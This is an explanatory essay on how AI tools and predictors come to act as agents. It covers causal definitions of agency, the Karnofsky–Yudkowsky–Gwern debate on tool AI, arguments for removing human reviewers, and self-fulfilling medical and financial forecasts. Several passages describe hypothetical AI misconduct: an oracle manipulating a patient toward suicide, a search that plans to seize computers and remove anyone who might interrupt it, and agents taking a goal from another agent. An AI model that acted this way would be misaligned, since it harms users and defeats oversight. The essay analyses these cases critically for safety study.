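# How Agency Emerges from AI Systems Designed to Be Non-Agentic

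## What separates a tool, a predictor and an agent

In artificial intelligence, agency is a system's capacity to steer events toward a goal. Many AI systems don't need it, and developers build some only to predict, answer questions or recommend. They do this partly for safety, since a system that pursues no goal should be less dangerous than one that acts. Yet such systems have come to pursue goals, or to work as parts of larger systems that do. People act on their answers, and programmers write code that searches their outputs for the most useful one. Training sometimes produces planning, or something like a character with aims, inside a model whose designers wanted only accurate predictions. Developers, users and markets also tend to keep the versions that get things done.

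Deciding whether a system has become an agent requires a definition of "agent", and the field does not agree on one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that it persists among today's leading companies. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and keeps control over how it does the task. Other definitions are much broader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, including a thermostat.

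### The basic terms

Three familiar machines are enough to fix the vocabulary. A route planner takes two addresses, computes the fastest way between them and shows it on a screen. It is a tool: a system that computes and displays a result, leaving it to a person whether to act. (Holden Karnofsky proposed building advanced AI along these lines, in a critique that Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, takes up.)

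A weather forecasting model uses today's pressure, temperature and wind to estimate the probability of rain tomorrow. It is a predictor, a model trained to estimate what is true or what comes next and scored only on accuracy. If it gives rain a 70 per cent chance, its score depends only on whether it rains, even if the forecast leads people to carry umbrellas.

An oracle is a system that can only answer questions, however it works internally. The category therefore overlaps with tools and predictors. A forecasting system that answers typed questions is both an oracle and a predictor, and it is also a tool for the farmer who consults it. Usage varies, and some commenters on Armstrong's post took an oracle to have a standing aim of giving good answers, which a tool would lack.

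A self-driving car reads its cameras and radar, sets the steering and brakes, and then reads its sensors again to detect a scene that its last action helped produce. It follows a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Mathematicians write a policy as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after the history h of everything the system has observed and done so far.

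Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a policy. It makes outputs more likely when they were followed by reward. Suppose a simulated car gains a point for each kilometre it covers and loses a thousand for a collision. Over many runs, the car becomes more likely to brake in situations where braking preceded high totals. Its reward depends on what its actions brought about, whereas developers can score the forecaster against old weather records, which its predictions cannot change. The finished car will not necessarily pursue points. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that systems trained to maximize a reward often pursue something else once they leave the training environment.

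Closing the loop means acting on a system's outputs and feeding the results back as its next input or training signal. The car does this continuously. A route planner's loop closes only when somebody drives the route and the phone reports the new position.

An agent, finally, is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, and would choose differently if those effects changed.

### Agency as a matter of degree

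Few systems clearly meet or clearly fail that definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy (how far the system runs without direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They apply the scales to four systems, including AlphaGo (Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go) and two chat models that newer ones have since surpassed.

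| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The systems can't be put in a single ranking, because AlphaGo needs less direction than ChatGPT-3.5 but can affect much less. The efficacy column matters most for systems that only give advice. ChatGPT-3.5 could only produce text, but it scores above AlphaGo on efficacy because people read the text and act on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this a mediated environment, meaning that the system affects the physical world only through people. On their scale, a system with intermediate influence in a mediated environment scores 3, the same as a system that has slight influence but moves physical objects itself. They also point out that the same model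 can have very different profiles depending on the software and tools around it.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts: generating actions toward an objective, modelling the outcomes of those actions, and adapting when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes. A thermostat has only the first, because it switches the heating according to the temperature but has no model of how heating works. A self-driving car has all three to some extent, since it models how steering and braking change its position and speed.

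### Two ways of attributing goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its composition and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is for cases where even the design stance is impractical. It treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's example is a chess computer that won't take your knight because it knows that doing so would lead to the loss of a rook. He holds that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's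 behavior, the thing really does have beliefs.

The stance is useful with the self-driving car because it lets a pedestrian predict that the car will slow down at the crossing without knowing its code. It adds very little with the route planner, because knowing that the planner shows the fastest route on its map is already enough to predict everything it will do.

The intentional stance is too easy to adopt. Dennett himself applies it to clams, apple trees and lightning. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can credit even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Mathematically, a reward function that equals zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. We therefore cannot determine a system's goals from its behaviour without some standard for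 which explanations are worth having.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by intervening on a system rather than just watching it. By this criterion, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly can block the water, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were widened.

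Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

against 0.30 for choosing left. Now make the ice worse, so that p falls to 0.25 and the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The two figures swap. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the new ice will set off to the left, away from the likely cheese, because setting off to the left is now how one arrives on the right. Its choice depends on what the choice brings about.

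Kenton and colleagues add a second check, which is to make the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by dropping it on a random square whatever it does. The mouse should then stop responding to where the cheese is. If it keeps responding, it wasn't doing so for the sake of the effects its choice had.

The route planner needs that second check because it appears to adapt, recommending another way when a road closes. By the causal criterion, it is not an agent. If its screen were disconnected, so that no driver saw its recommendations, it would go on recomputing routes just as before. If drivers began always taking the second route on the list, a system that aimed to shorten journeys would put the fastest route second once the change was known, but the planner would still put it first.

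The car meets the criterion for some changes but not others. On a wet road, where the brakes have less effect, software that estimates tyre grip and plans accordingly will brake earlier, as the criterion requires. But if the steering linkage were reversed, so that a command to turn left turned the wheels right, a car whose software could not detect the fault would drive off the road. Kenton and colleagues accept that a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is, because retraining under the new conditions would yield a different policy. So the car is an agent with respect to changes it can detect and plan around, and the developer must retrain it to adapt to the others.

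The criterion also has a practical limit. The proof that the procedure finds the agents in a system assumes, among other things, that agents know about each change and respond to it optimally. Real systems make mistakes, so a failure to adapt may reflect incompetence rather than the lack of a goal.

### Where a goal can reside

The car and its training already suggest that the question "is it an agent?" needs a boundary. A goal can reside in three places.

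It can be inside the model, when the model's computation evaluates the consequences of its outputs. The car's planning software is an example.

It can be in the program that calls the model. Imagine a ship whose navigation program asks a weather forecaster for the winds along each of a thousand possible courses, works out the arrival time for each, steers along the quickest, and repeats this every hour. The forecaster estimates wind and nothing else. The aim of arriving early is in a few lines of ordinary code. (When such code calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results to it, programmers speak of a scaffold.)

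The people and machines around a system can also adapt its output to its effects, even if the system does not do so by itself. Suppose a delivery company tells its drivers to follow a route planner, records which parcels arrive late, and pays engineers to adjust the planner until fewer do. If drivers started taking the second route on the list, the late parcels would show up in the records and the engineers would reorder the list.

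Whether a thermostat counts as an agent can depend on whether its designers are included in the system. Levine describes a thermostat whose output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It cools the room, and the falling temperature makes it keep cooling. The thermostat alone therefore fails the causal test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. They think this holds widely, and that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

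An analyst who draws an agent's boundary in the wrong place can miss a goal. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement-learning design with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic forecasts the reward that each action would bring. Its score is −(R − Y)², where Y is its forecast for the chosen action and R is the reward that followed, so it does best by being accurate. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Together they steer the world toward high reward, although neither part has that as its own objective. An analyst who modelled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

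Abel and colleagues conclude from cases like these that agency can only be measured relative to an arbitrary frame, which includes choices about where the system's boundary lies and what counts as a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

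The dispute matters more for theory than for practice. Once people choose the boundary and the variables, the interventions that Kenton and colleagues describe give a definite result. Two people who disagree about the thermostat may just have drawn different boundaries.

### Whether software can have goals of its own

A more basic objection is that AI systems have no goals of their own, because people set their goals for them. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that agency requires an intention of one's own, an inner representation of the situation, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He writes that AI systems receive their "intentions" from outside and that developers introduce any randomness in their behaviour. In his view, they remain tools, however complicated, and calling them agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy them.

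The causal criterion concerns how a system behaves when the effects of its actions change, so it does not depend on where the system's goal came from. A self-driving car brakes earlier in the rain even though a passenger chose its destination. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends, since a system can find its own way to an objective that somebody else chose. The criterion does not exclude deterministic systems either, since the mouse's best policy is deterministic.

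Rehak's claim that these systems lack any inner representation is harder to defend for the more adaptable ones. Levine reports that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved, roughly, that if a system responds almost optimally to a wide enough range of changes in its environment, one can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from the system's behaviour. The theorem does not establish how the system stores such a model. People do not always supply the goal directly, either. Levine notes that in a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that another AI agent had given them.

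Only the objection's point about responsibility holds. Calling a car an agent in the causal sense does not imply that the car is conscious, and it does not excuse the manufacturer.

Four questions bring out the structure of any particular case:

1. What did the designers build the part to do?
2. What closed the loop between its outputs and their effects?
3. Where does the goal reside: in the model, in the program that calls it, or in the wider arrangement?
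4. What would remove it?

In the ship example, the designers built the forecaster to estimate wind. The navigation program created a feedback loop by steering on the forecasts and requesting new ones from each new position. The goal of arriving early is in the lines of that program that rank the courses, so deleting those lines would remove the goal, while retraining the forecaster would leave it unchanged.

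## The argument that useful tools tend to become agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group working to make advanced AI safe. One of his objections was that the institute assumed any artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks) would be an agent. Karnofsky expected it to be a tool, and thought a tool would be much safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year. In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern went further and argued that agents would outperform tools even at the work tools are supposed to be good at.

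### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky's model, in the text that a LessWrong post reprints as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program scores routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and a driver who dislikes the top one can change the settings and get another. The program has no quantity of its own to maximize, so it has no reason to trick her. Karnofsky generalized this into two sets of instructions:

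- **Tool:** (1) calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given the data D; (2) summarize the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and other actions that score well.
- **Agent:** (1) calculate which action A would maximize P, given D; (2) execute A.

Step 1 is the same for tools and agents. Karnofsky claimed that programmers can separate it from step 2 in most or all modern software, so they can always choose to display a result instead of acting on it. He suspected, though without much confidence, that intelligence itself works this way, listing and scoring options before carrying one out. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, and software kept getting more intelligent, so he thought tools "ought to be our default picture" of AGI.

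Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype. In their published emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketched the program in a few lines of code. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn answered that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the predictor and carries out whatever it returns. His example was a loop that queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere.

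Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be easy, but he didn't see why anyone would want to. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, and that connecting them was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn also predicted that rival groups would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for the next human instruction. Karnofsky accepted that this pressure would exist but gave it little weight, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a system to gain a decisive lead without letting it act on its own.

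Programmers can build a tool by leaving out the executing step because that step is separable from the rest of the system. For the same reason, somebody else can easily add it back and turn the tool into an agent.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argues that work on safe agents would not be wasted even if tools turned out to be the better design. He reasons that any powerful planner needs a predictive model of the world and some way of identifying the user within that model, so a tool and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside.

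His second point is that "show the user a plan" conceals hard problems. Google Maps doesn't check every route. It uses computational shortcuts, which can affect which good but imperfect route it finds. For open-ended problems, the answer will depend on which solutions the algorithm can easily generate as well as on what the user asked for. Summarizing the plan for the user is even harder. If someone asks a chess computer why she should move her pawn, the true explanation is a tree of billions of positions. After a few answers like that, the designers will require plans that users can understand, and the program will then have to choose explanations by predicting how people will react to them.

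Yudkowsky adapts a commenter's example of how this can go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that if it tells him he will soon die of the disease whatever he does, he will end his own life. It tells him this because his death would eliminate the disease at no cost.

The most damaging part of the reply is that a program that selects its explanations by the reactions they will produce is an agent in the causal sense, because it chooses its outputs for their effects, even though it only displays text.

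Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more careful design. He took AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and proposed computing its policy without running it. A fixed procedure, with no goal of its own, would print the policy and answer questions about its consequences. People would inspect the result, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky objected that nobody would know what AIXI's internal representations referred to, and he doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan without considering which statements people would understand. This second objection is weak for a route on a map, which a fixed display can show well, but much stronger for a research programme that no person could have devised.

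Karnofsky's design also ends in an interesting place. Once the policies have proved reliably safe, he writes, "more automation may be called for".

Yudkowsky's third point, about the forecast, is that tools were not the obvious answer for leading AI researchers, most of whom had quite different proposals, and that most software doesn't make suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without user approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how common advisory software is because it is the software they notice. His last point, that the world needs specialists who can judge which designs are safe, defended his institute and has no bearing on whether tools become agents.

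### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a cumulative case that comes down to seven premises. Four are economic:

1. People want results, and a tool's output is only a step toward one.
2. As software gets faster, the person who approves its decisions accounts for more and more of the delay.
3. As software gets better, that person corrects fewer errors and eventually adds more than she removes.
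4. In markets and wars, those who use faster and cheaper systems beat those who don't, and somebody will always be willing to use them.

The other three concern intelligence:

5. A system learns and reasons better if it can choose its data, its computations and its experiments.
6. These choices are actions, so the methods that train systems to act, above all reinforcement learning, are also the way to make the choices well.
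7. An agent can do whatever a tool does, simply by declining to act, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

Gwern concludes that agents will outperform tools at both acting and thinking, and that a world that relies on tools is therefore unstable.

The first premise is easy to accept. Someone who searches a photo collection wants one particular photo and doesn't care about the classifier's error rate. Someone who asks for directions would usually prefer to arrive without driving.

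Premise 2 rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when part of it speeds up. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time for each decision, and engineers make everything else s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large s gets, this can't exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay. With h = 0.5, even infinitely fast software would only double the speed. (Gwern also writes that eliminating a step which takes 10 per cent of the time raises output by at most 10 per cent. The correct figure is about 11, because 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.)

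The same arithmetic shows why the pressure to turn a tool into an agent grows as the tool gets faster. Suppose the software and the person each take ten seconds per decision. Removing the person would double the speed. If engineers then cut the software's share to a tenth of a second, removing the person would reduce the time per decision from 10.1 seconds to 0.1, making the process 101 times faster.

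But Amdahl's law is about the time a single decision takes when its steps happen in sequence. A company that needs more decisions, rather than faster ones, can hire more reviewers. A reviewer can also approve a plan that covers thousands of actions, or check a sample of them. None of this helps a trader who must react within microseconds, but many decisions don't need that speed. A hospital choosing a drug for a three-year trial gains very little by skipping a day of review.

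To support premise 3, Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings. Chess suits this argument unusually well, since the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. But a person who reviews medical or legal advice may also supply information about what the client wants that better calculation doesn't replace.

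Gwern cites YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning as a commercial example of premise 4. He concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of correlated failures, such as someone hacking an entire drone fleet, "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents. He insists only that the pressure to adopt them will remain.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

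The half of the essay about intelligence is more original, and its clearest example is active learning. An active learner chooses which examples to have labelled, while an ordinary classifier learns from whatever labelled examples its developers supply.

Suppose an engineer needs to find the temperature at which a plastic starts to fail, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test costs money. If she tests at random temperatures, she needs on the order of a thousand tests to find the threshold to within about a degree. If she starts at 500 and halves the remaining range each time, she needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. More generally, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) tests instead of 1/ε. Gwern takes these rates from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles. They hold for a toy problem, and the savings in practice vary a good deal.

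Similarly, a network that can decide how long to keep working on an input will use more computation on hard cases and less on easy ones. Experiments matter most where success is rare. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system trained only on it could never learn to grip. A system that tries its best movement so far, observes the result and adjusts can improve from there.

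The examples establish premise 5. Premise 6 is weaker, because Gwern uses "action" for almost any choice in a computation, including attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on the relevant parts of its input. Language models that only predict text use attention throughout, and it improves their predictions without giving them any aim concerning the outside world. A tool can therefore have much of what Gwern calls agency and still be just a tool. Halving an interval is another example. It takes a few lines of ordinary code, which choose each test for its effect, but that effect is only a narrower range.

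Even when a system needs information from the world, the model doesn't have to decide to gather it. Karnofsky had already suggested that a tool could report which data it lacked and why, and leave people to collect them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a similar answer to the worry that non-agentic systems would be outcompeted. Its design puts the searches and database queries in an explicit, audited scaffold and gives the predictor only the results, so the overall system is active but the predictor is not. According to the paper, this depends on developers not training the predictor on the downstream results of its outputs, which would bring back the selection for consequences that the design was meant to exclude. Gwern would presumably say that competition will push developers to train it that way.

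### What the superset proof shows

Premise 7 has a proof, which Gwern himself calls trivial. Let T be the set of policies open to a tool, which can only display answers, and let A be the set open to an agent, which can display answers and also act. Every policy in T is in A too. If V measures how well a policy performs, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T,

since enlarging a set can't lower its maximum. Where action is useless, the best agent doesn't act and the two sides are equal.

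The inequality is correct, but it compares only the best members of each set. The same inclusion also gives

min V over A ≤ min V over T.

So the worst agent is at least as bad as the worst tool, and it may be far worse when the available actions include trading or flying a drone. Both inequalities matter to anyone who can't predict which agent training will produce.

The proof also leaves out cost. Suppose one system screens molecules for possible drugs, and a second can also order laboratory tests. The second could match the first by never ordering a test, but to learn when tests are worth ordering, it has to order some, pay for them and wait for the results. If V doesn't include those expenses, the second system may perform better and still be a worse purchase. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computation to train, though he expects their advantage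 to grow with larger datasets and harder tasks.

Training produces whatever policy the learning procedure reaches with the available data and time, rather than the best possible policy, and a larger set of policies can be harder to search. Gwern acknowledges this in his caveats that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for exploration to pay off. Without those conditions, a developer with a fixed budget might well get better results by building a tool than by building an agent.

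### The case for lasting tools

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gives the most detailed alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes general intelligence as an open-ended collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can keep extending its abilities without any single system that improves itself or holds an overall goal. Agents are one kind of product the collection can supply. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report gives the example of a future Google Translate that handles complicated multilingual puns better than any human translator and is still just a translation app.

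Drexler's services could in principle do anything that an AGI agent could do. He argues that combining all these abilities in one agent would bring no clear benefit and would make the result harder to align with what people want. In response to the argument from speed, he says that tactical situations may require responses faster than any person can give, but people can still make the strategic choices at their own pace, picking from excellent options that the services have prepared. By Amdahl's law, removing a person who sets the direction once a month would save almost no time, because her decisions take up a tiny fraction of the total.

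Developers now sell single models that translate, write software and answer medical questions, which counts against the narrow specialization in this picture. The tasks could still stay bounded, because a model that knows about many subjects can stop when it has answered the question.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a simpler comparison in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A forklift adds strength to whoever drives it and has no destination of its own. On this view, language models supply intelligence in the same way, for other people's purposes. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that great capability must come with goals. It is less reassuring about the whole system, because the driver can be a program. If Tallinn's master loop directs the model, the combined system is an agent whose goal is in the loop.

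The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the economics of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread only as fast as organizations and institutions change, which is much slower than laboratories improve their models. They also argue that there are options between having a person approve every action and leaving a system uncontrolled, such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Companies have commercial reasons to use these controls, since a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

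Liability can outweigh speed when a firm decides whether to keep human review. Suppose that skipping review saves the firm $5 per decision but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10 per decision, so the firm should keep the reviewer. If the law lets the firm pass the loss on to its customers, it saves money by removing the reviewer. The choice therefore depends on who pays for errors, how likely they are and whether a reviewer would catch them, as well as on speed.

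Law and public opinion can change those terms for a whole industry. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), notes that serious accidents could change regulation and liability enough to make further steps commercially infeasible even where they remain technically possible. But it adds that economic and military rivalry might override such limits. Gwern's fourth premise is strongest here, since a country can regulate its own companies but not its rivals' armies.

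### Three conclusions that need different premises

People often treat three conclusions from this debate as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, states that tools "naturally evolve toward agency" because complex tasks require autonomous optimization under uncertainty. The quoted phrase could mean that people will build agents, that agents will replace tools, or that tools become agents by themselves.

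*Agents will be built.* This is the only one of the three conclusions that survives the replies. It requires only premise 1, that acting systems are useful to somebody, and the second half of premise 4, that somebody is willing to build them. It holds whether or not agency makes a system more intelligent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls it debatable whether a sufficiently capable AI must be agentic, but likely that people will choose to make AI more agentic. Genewein and colleagues hold a similar view. Even Drexler thinks that AGI agents will probably arrive unless somebody prevents it. Companies already sell less general agents.

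*Tools will be displaced.* This is a much larger claim, because it covers nearly every use. It requires premises 2 and 3 to hold in most kinds of work, and the advantages of speed to outweigh the drawbacks of error, liability and distrust. The intelligence premises would support the claim if agents also gave better answers, but the superset proof can't show that they do so at a price people will pay. Displacement is also ambiguous. An agent that plans deliveries may call a route planner thousands of times a day. The tool is then used more than ever, and the agent has replaced only the person who used to read its output.

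None of the four economic premises supports the claim that a tool left alone turns into an agent. They describe what buyers, companies and armies will do, and a route planner that nobody modifies stays a route planner however strong the demand for self-driving cars. Gwern's best example also depends on people, though his title suggests that tools become agents on their own. He calls Google Maps a "secret agent" because Google constantly experiments on its users, observes how they respond and keeps the changes that increase usage.

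Only a process inside the system or its training can support this third conclusion. Nick Bostrom described one in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage Gwern quotes. A program that searches for solutions to hard problems may also plan how to search, and a sufficiently powerful search could find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. Armstrong similarly argues that the best plan for a goal may use the AI itself. Training may be another such process. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants an agent. It separately observes that companies build agents because users and investors ask for them, which could be true even if the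 claim about training is false.

Agency can also move from users to a tool without any change in the software, so examining only the program would not reveal the shift. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) models users who are unsure of their own goals and rely on a tool so complex that they can't learn to do without it. In the model, it becomes easier for these users to let the tool set the policy, and they end up carrying out its decisions.

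## Forecasts that people act on

Hospitals already use forecasts to decide who gets a treatment. Researchers fit a statistical model to past patient records to estimate, for example, a new patient's chance of surviving six months. The hospital then sets a threshold, and only patients above it get the treatment. The model only predicts, but together with the threshold it forms a policy. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer this way to avoid harsh treatment that they expect to be futile.

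### How a model can stay accurate while patients do worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that treats end-stage cancer with radiotherapy and wants to spare some patients the side effects. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. The centre then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

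Some invented figures show what this does to the model's measured accuracy. Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common, and six-month survival is as follows:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 65% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |

When everyone gets radiotherapy, the survival rates are 70 and 50 per cent. Under the new policy they are 70 and 30 per cent, so 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. Such a model is usually judged by its discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.70 under the new policy. The model seems to have improved because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups' survival rates.

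Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting with two groups of patients. They prove that if the treatment helps everyone and the hospital switches from treating all patients to treating only those with a good prognosis, the model's discrimination can't fall. The problem therefore doesn't depend on unusual numbers.

A second measure, calibration, would have revealed the problem here. It compares predicted with actual frequencies, and only 30 per cent of the patients with a predicted survival of 50 per cent survived. But a beneficial model fails this check too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Van Amsterdam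 and colleagues show that a model that stays calibrated after deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Poor calibration may therefore mean that the model has changed outcomes, for better or worse.

Retraining the model removes even this warning. In the radiotherapy example, a model retrained on the new records would predict 30 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is now correct, and the centre would keep withholding treatment from them. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a more extreme hypothetical case. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for one group of transplant patients, and the hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients above 10 per cent. The excluded patients die, so the retrained model predicts a zero per cent chance of survival for that group.

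The best patient data on this problem concern doctors' forecasts rather than a model's. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,431 comatose patients who had died, mostly after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. For each patient, experts from a group of 38 estimated the chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued. In 913 cases at least one expert put the chance at 1 per cent or more, and in 227 of those every expert who reviewed the case did. The median estimate was still below 1 per cent, and these are opinions about an outcome nobody can now observe. The problem persists because, as *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out, doctors can't learn from a mistaken prognosis if acting on it ends the patient's life.

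### Performative prediction and its fixed points

A performative prediction changes the chance of what it predicts once it is announced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that classes a borrower as risky and charges her more interest, which may cause the default the bank expected. A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it.

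The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this influence made reliable economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after a forecaster has announced the probability p. A forecast is honest if p = f(p), meaning that it's still correct after people have reacted to it. Such a value of p is called a fixed point. If f is continuous, at least one exists, because the graph of f is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, and it must touch the diagonal, where p = f(p).

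Take a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and suppose that

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Even if the paper announces a zero chance of a run, the chance is 10 per cent. Higher forecasts frighten more depositors, which makes a run more likely. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance of a run, is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Suppose the paper's model starts at 0.9, and its developers retrain it after each round on what happened at similar banks. An announcement of 0.9 produces runs 82 per cent of the time, so the next forecast is 0.82. That produces runs 75.6 per cent of the time, so the forecast after that is 0.756. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.54.

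Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who founded the study of performative prediction in machine learning in 2020, proved a general version of this result, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present. A model is stable if retraining it on the data its own deployment produces would leave it unchanged. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the training gradient responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.8, which gives the factor of 0.8 above.

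A stable forecast can lead to a bad outcome, and several forecasts can be stable at once. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a bank whose depositors react to forecasts so that 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all honest. With their formula, retraining from a first forecast of 59 per cent would drift down to 10, while retraining from 61 would drift up to 90. The bank's fate would depend on an arbitrary starting point, although no part of the system preferred either result.

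### When influence improves the score

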